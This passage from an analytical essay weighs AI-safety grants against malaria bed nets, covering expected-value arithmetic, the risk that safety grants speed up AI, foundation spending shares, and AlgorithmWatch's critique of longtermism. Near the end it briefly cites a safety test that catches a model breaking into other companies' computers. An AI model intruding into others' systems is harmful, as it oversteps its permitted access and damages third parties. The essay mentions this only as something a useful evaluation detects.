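| 10% | 8,200 | 820 | 82 |
| 1% | 820 | 82 | 8 |
| 0.1% | 82 | 8 | 0.8 |

AI safety is more cost-effective than nets in three of the nine cases and less cost-effective in six, whether saving a life with nets costs $4,000 or $8,000. The highest result is 10,000 times the lowest. The donor therefore needs to know more about AI, and more research on the cost of saving a life with nets would hardly help.

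Counting years of life instead of lives can also shift the result, though by a smaller amount. Nets mostly save young children. If each child would otherwise lose 60 years of life, while the average person would lose 40 in an extinction, the grant has to reduce the risk 1.5 times as much to save as many years of life as the nets.

The greatest difficulty is that a grant might increase the risk it was meant to reduce. It could help found a company that speeds up the AI race, or produce a technique that makes models more useful before it makes them safer. A grant that raised the risk by one in a million would cause 8,200 deaths in expectation. A charity that buys bed nets can waste money, but it is very unlikely to do harm on that scale.

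Coefficient Giving admits that formal estimates of cost-effectiveness are less useful for catastrophic risks, where the goal is so hard to measure, and it relies more on intermediate goals and its staff's judgement. GiveWell funds only programmes that it rates at least eight times as cost-effective as a fixed benchmark. GiveWell's method is the better choice for a donor who wants confidence that a gift will relieve need, but a donor who insists on it for every gift will never pay to prevent a disaster that has not happened before.

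Many effective altruists avoid choosing between global health and AI safety by funding both. Coefficient Giving says that its health grants have saved more than 100,000 lives, and it helped to pay for late-stage trials of the R21 malaria vaccine. In *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), GiveWell announced a commitment from Coefficient Giving large enough to pay for more than two years of GiveWell's grants at their 2025 rate. This is a good answer to the claim that these donors ignore the poor, but it does not justify the amount they give to AI safety. The share of the foundation's giving that goes to AI safety has grown from about 12 per cent up to 2023 to about a third in 2025, when it directed just over $1 billion in all (Berger, *2025 Letter from the CEO*, 2026).

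The objection about present need also applies to funding within AI. In October 2025 Ford, Omidyar and eight other foundations launched Humanity AI, which will spend $500 million over five years on AI's effects on democracy, education, work, culture and security, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Philanthropic Giants Unite on $500 Million Ethical AI Effort* (2025). That averages $100 million a year, a tenth of what Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. Other donors also pay for research on present harms, so the true gap may be smaller.

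### AlgorithmWatch's middle position

Loi and colleagues share longtermists' concern for future people and are willing to use forecasting and other quantitative methods, but they reject expected value reasoning that lets extinction outweigh every present harm. This criticism works against a donor who counts all future generations. It is weaker against one who counts only the living, since nets came out ahead in most of the table's comparisons.

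Loi and colleagues also think that longtermism suits AI companies, because profits are safe if superintelligence stays under control and no longer matter if it kills everyone. A company can therefore worry about extinction in public at no cost to its investors. But the halt to AI development that some safety campaigners want would cost investors money.

Their evidence of influence is more specific. In 2022 an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed Max Katz with the US senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. The case shows that donors gained access, but not that Heinrich did anything differently. Paying for a senator's adviser is also very different from relieving need, and voters who dislike the donor's priorities cannot vote the donor out.

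AlgorithmWatch would rather hold companies and governments to account. It develops ways to assess how AI systems affect people's basic rights, tests the information chatbots give voters before elections, and investigates data centres and the conditions of workers who train AI. Loi and colleagues suggest that such work may also reduce extreme risks. Rights violations can weaken democracies, which may then fail to cooperate with other countries, and without cooperation countries may be unable to deal with a threat to everyone's survival.

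They concede that this needs more research. If each of the three steps had a one-in-ten chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would have a one-in-a-thousand chance, though those figures would be as much guesswork as any estimate of extinction from AI. But a donor who pays to expose a discriminatory algorithm helps the people it harmed even if the sequence is wrong and no catastrophe was coming. Some safety grants have the same advantage. A test that catches a model breaking into other companies' computers is useful to those companies now, whatever superintelligence turns out to be like.
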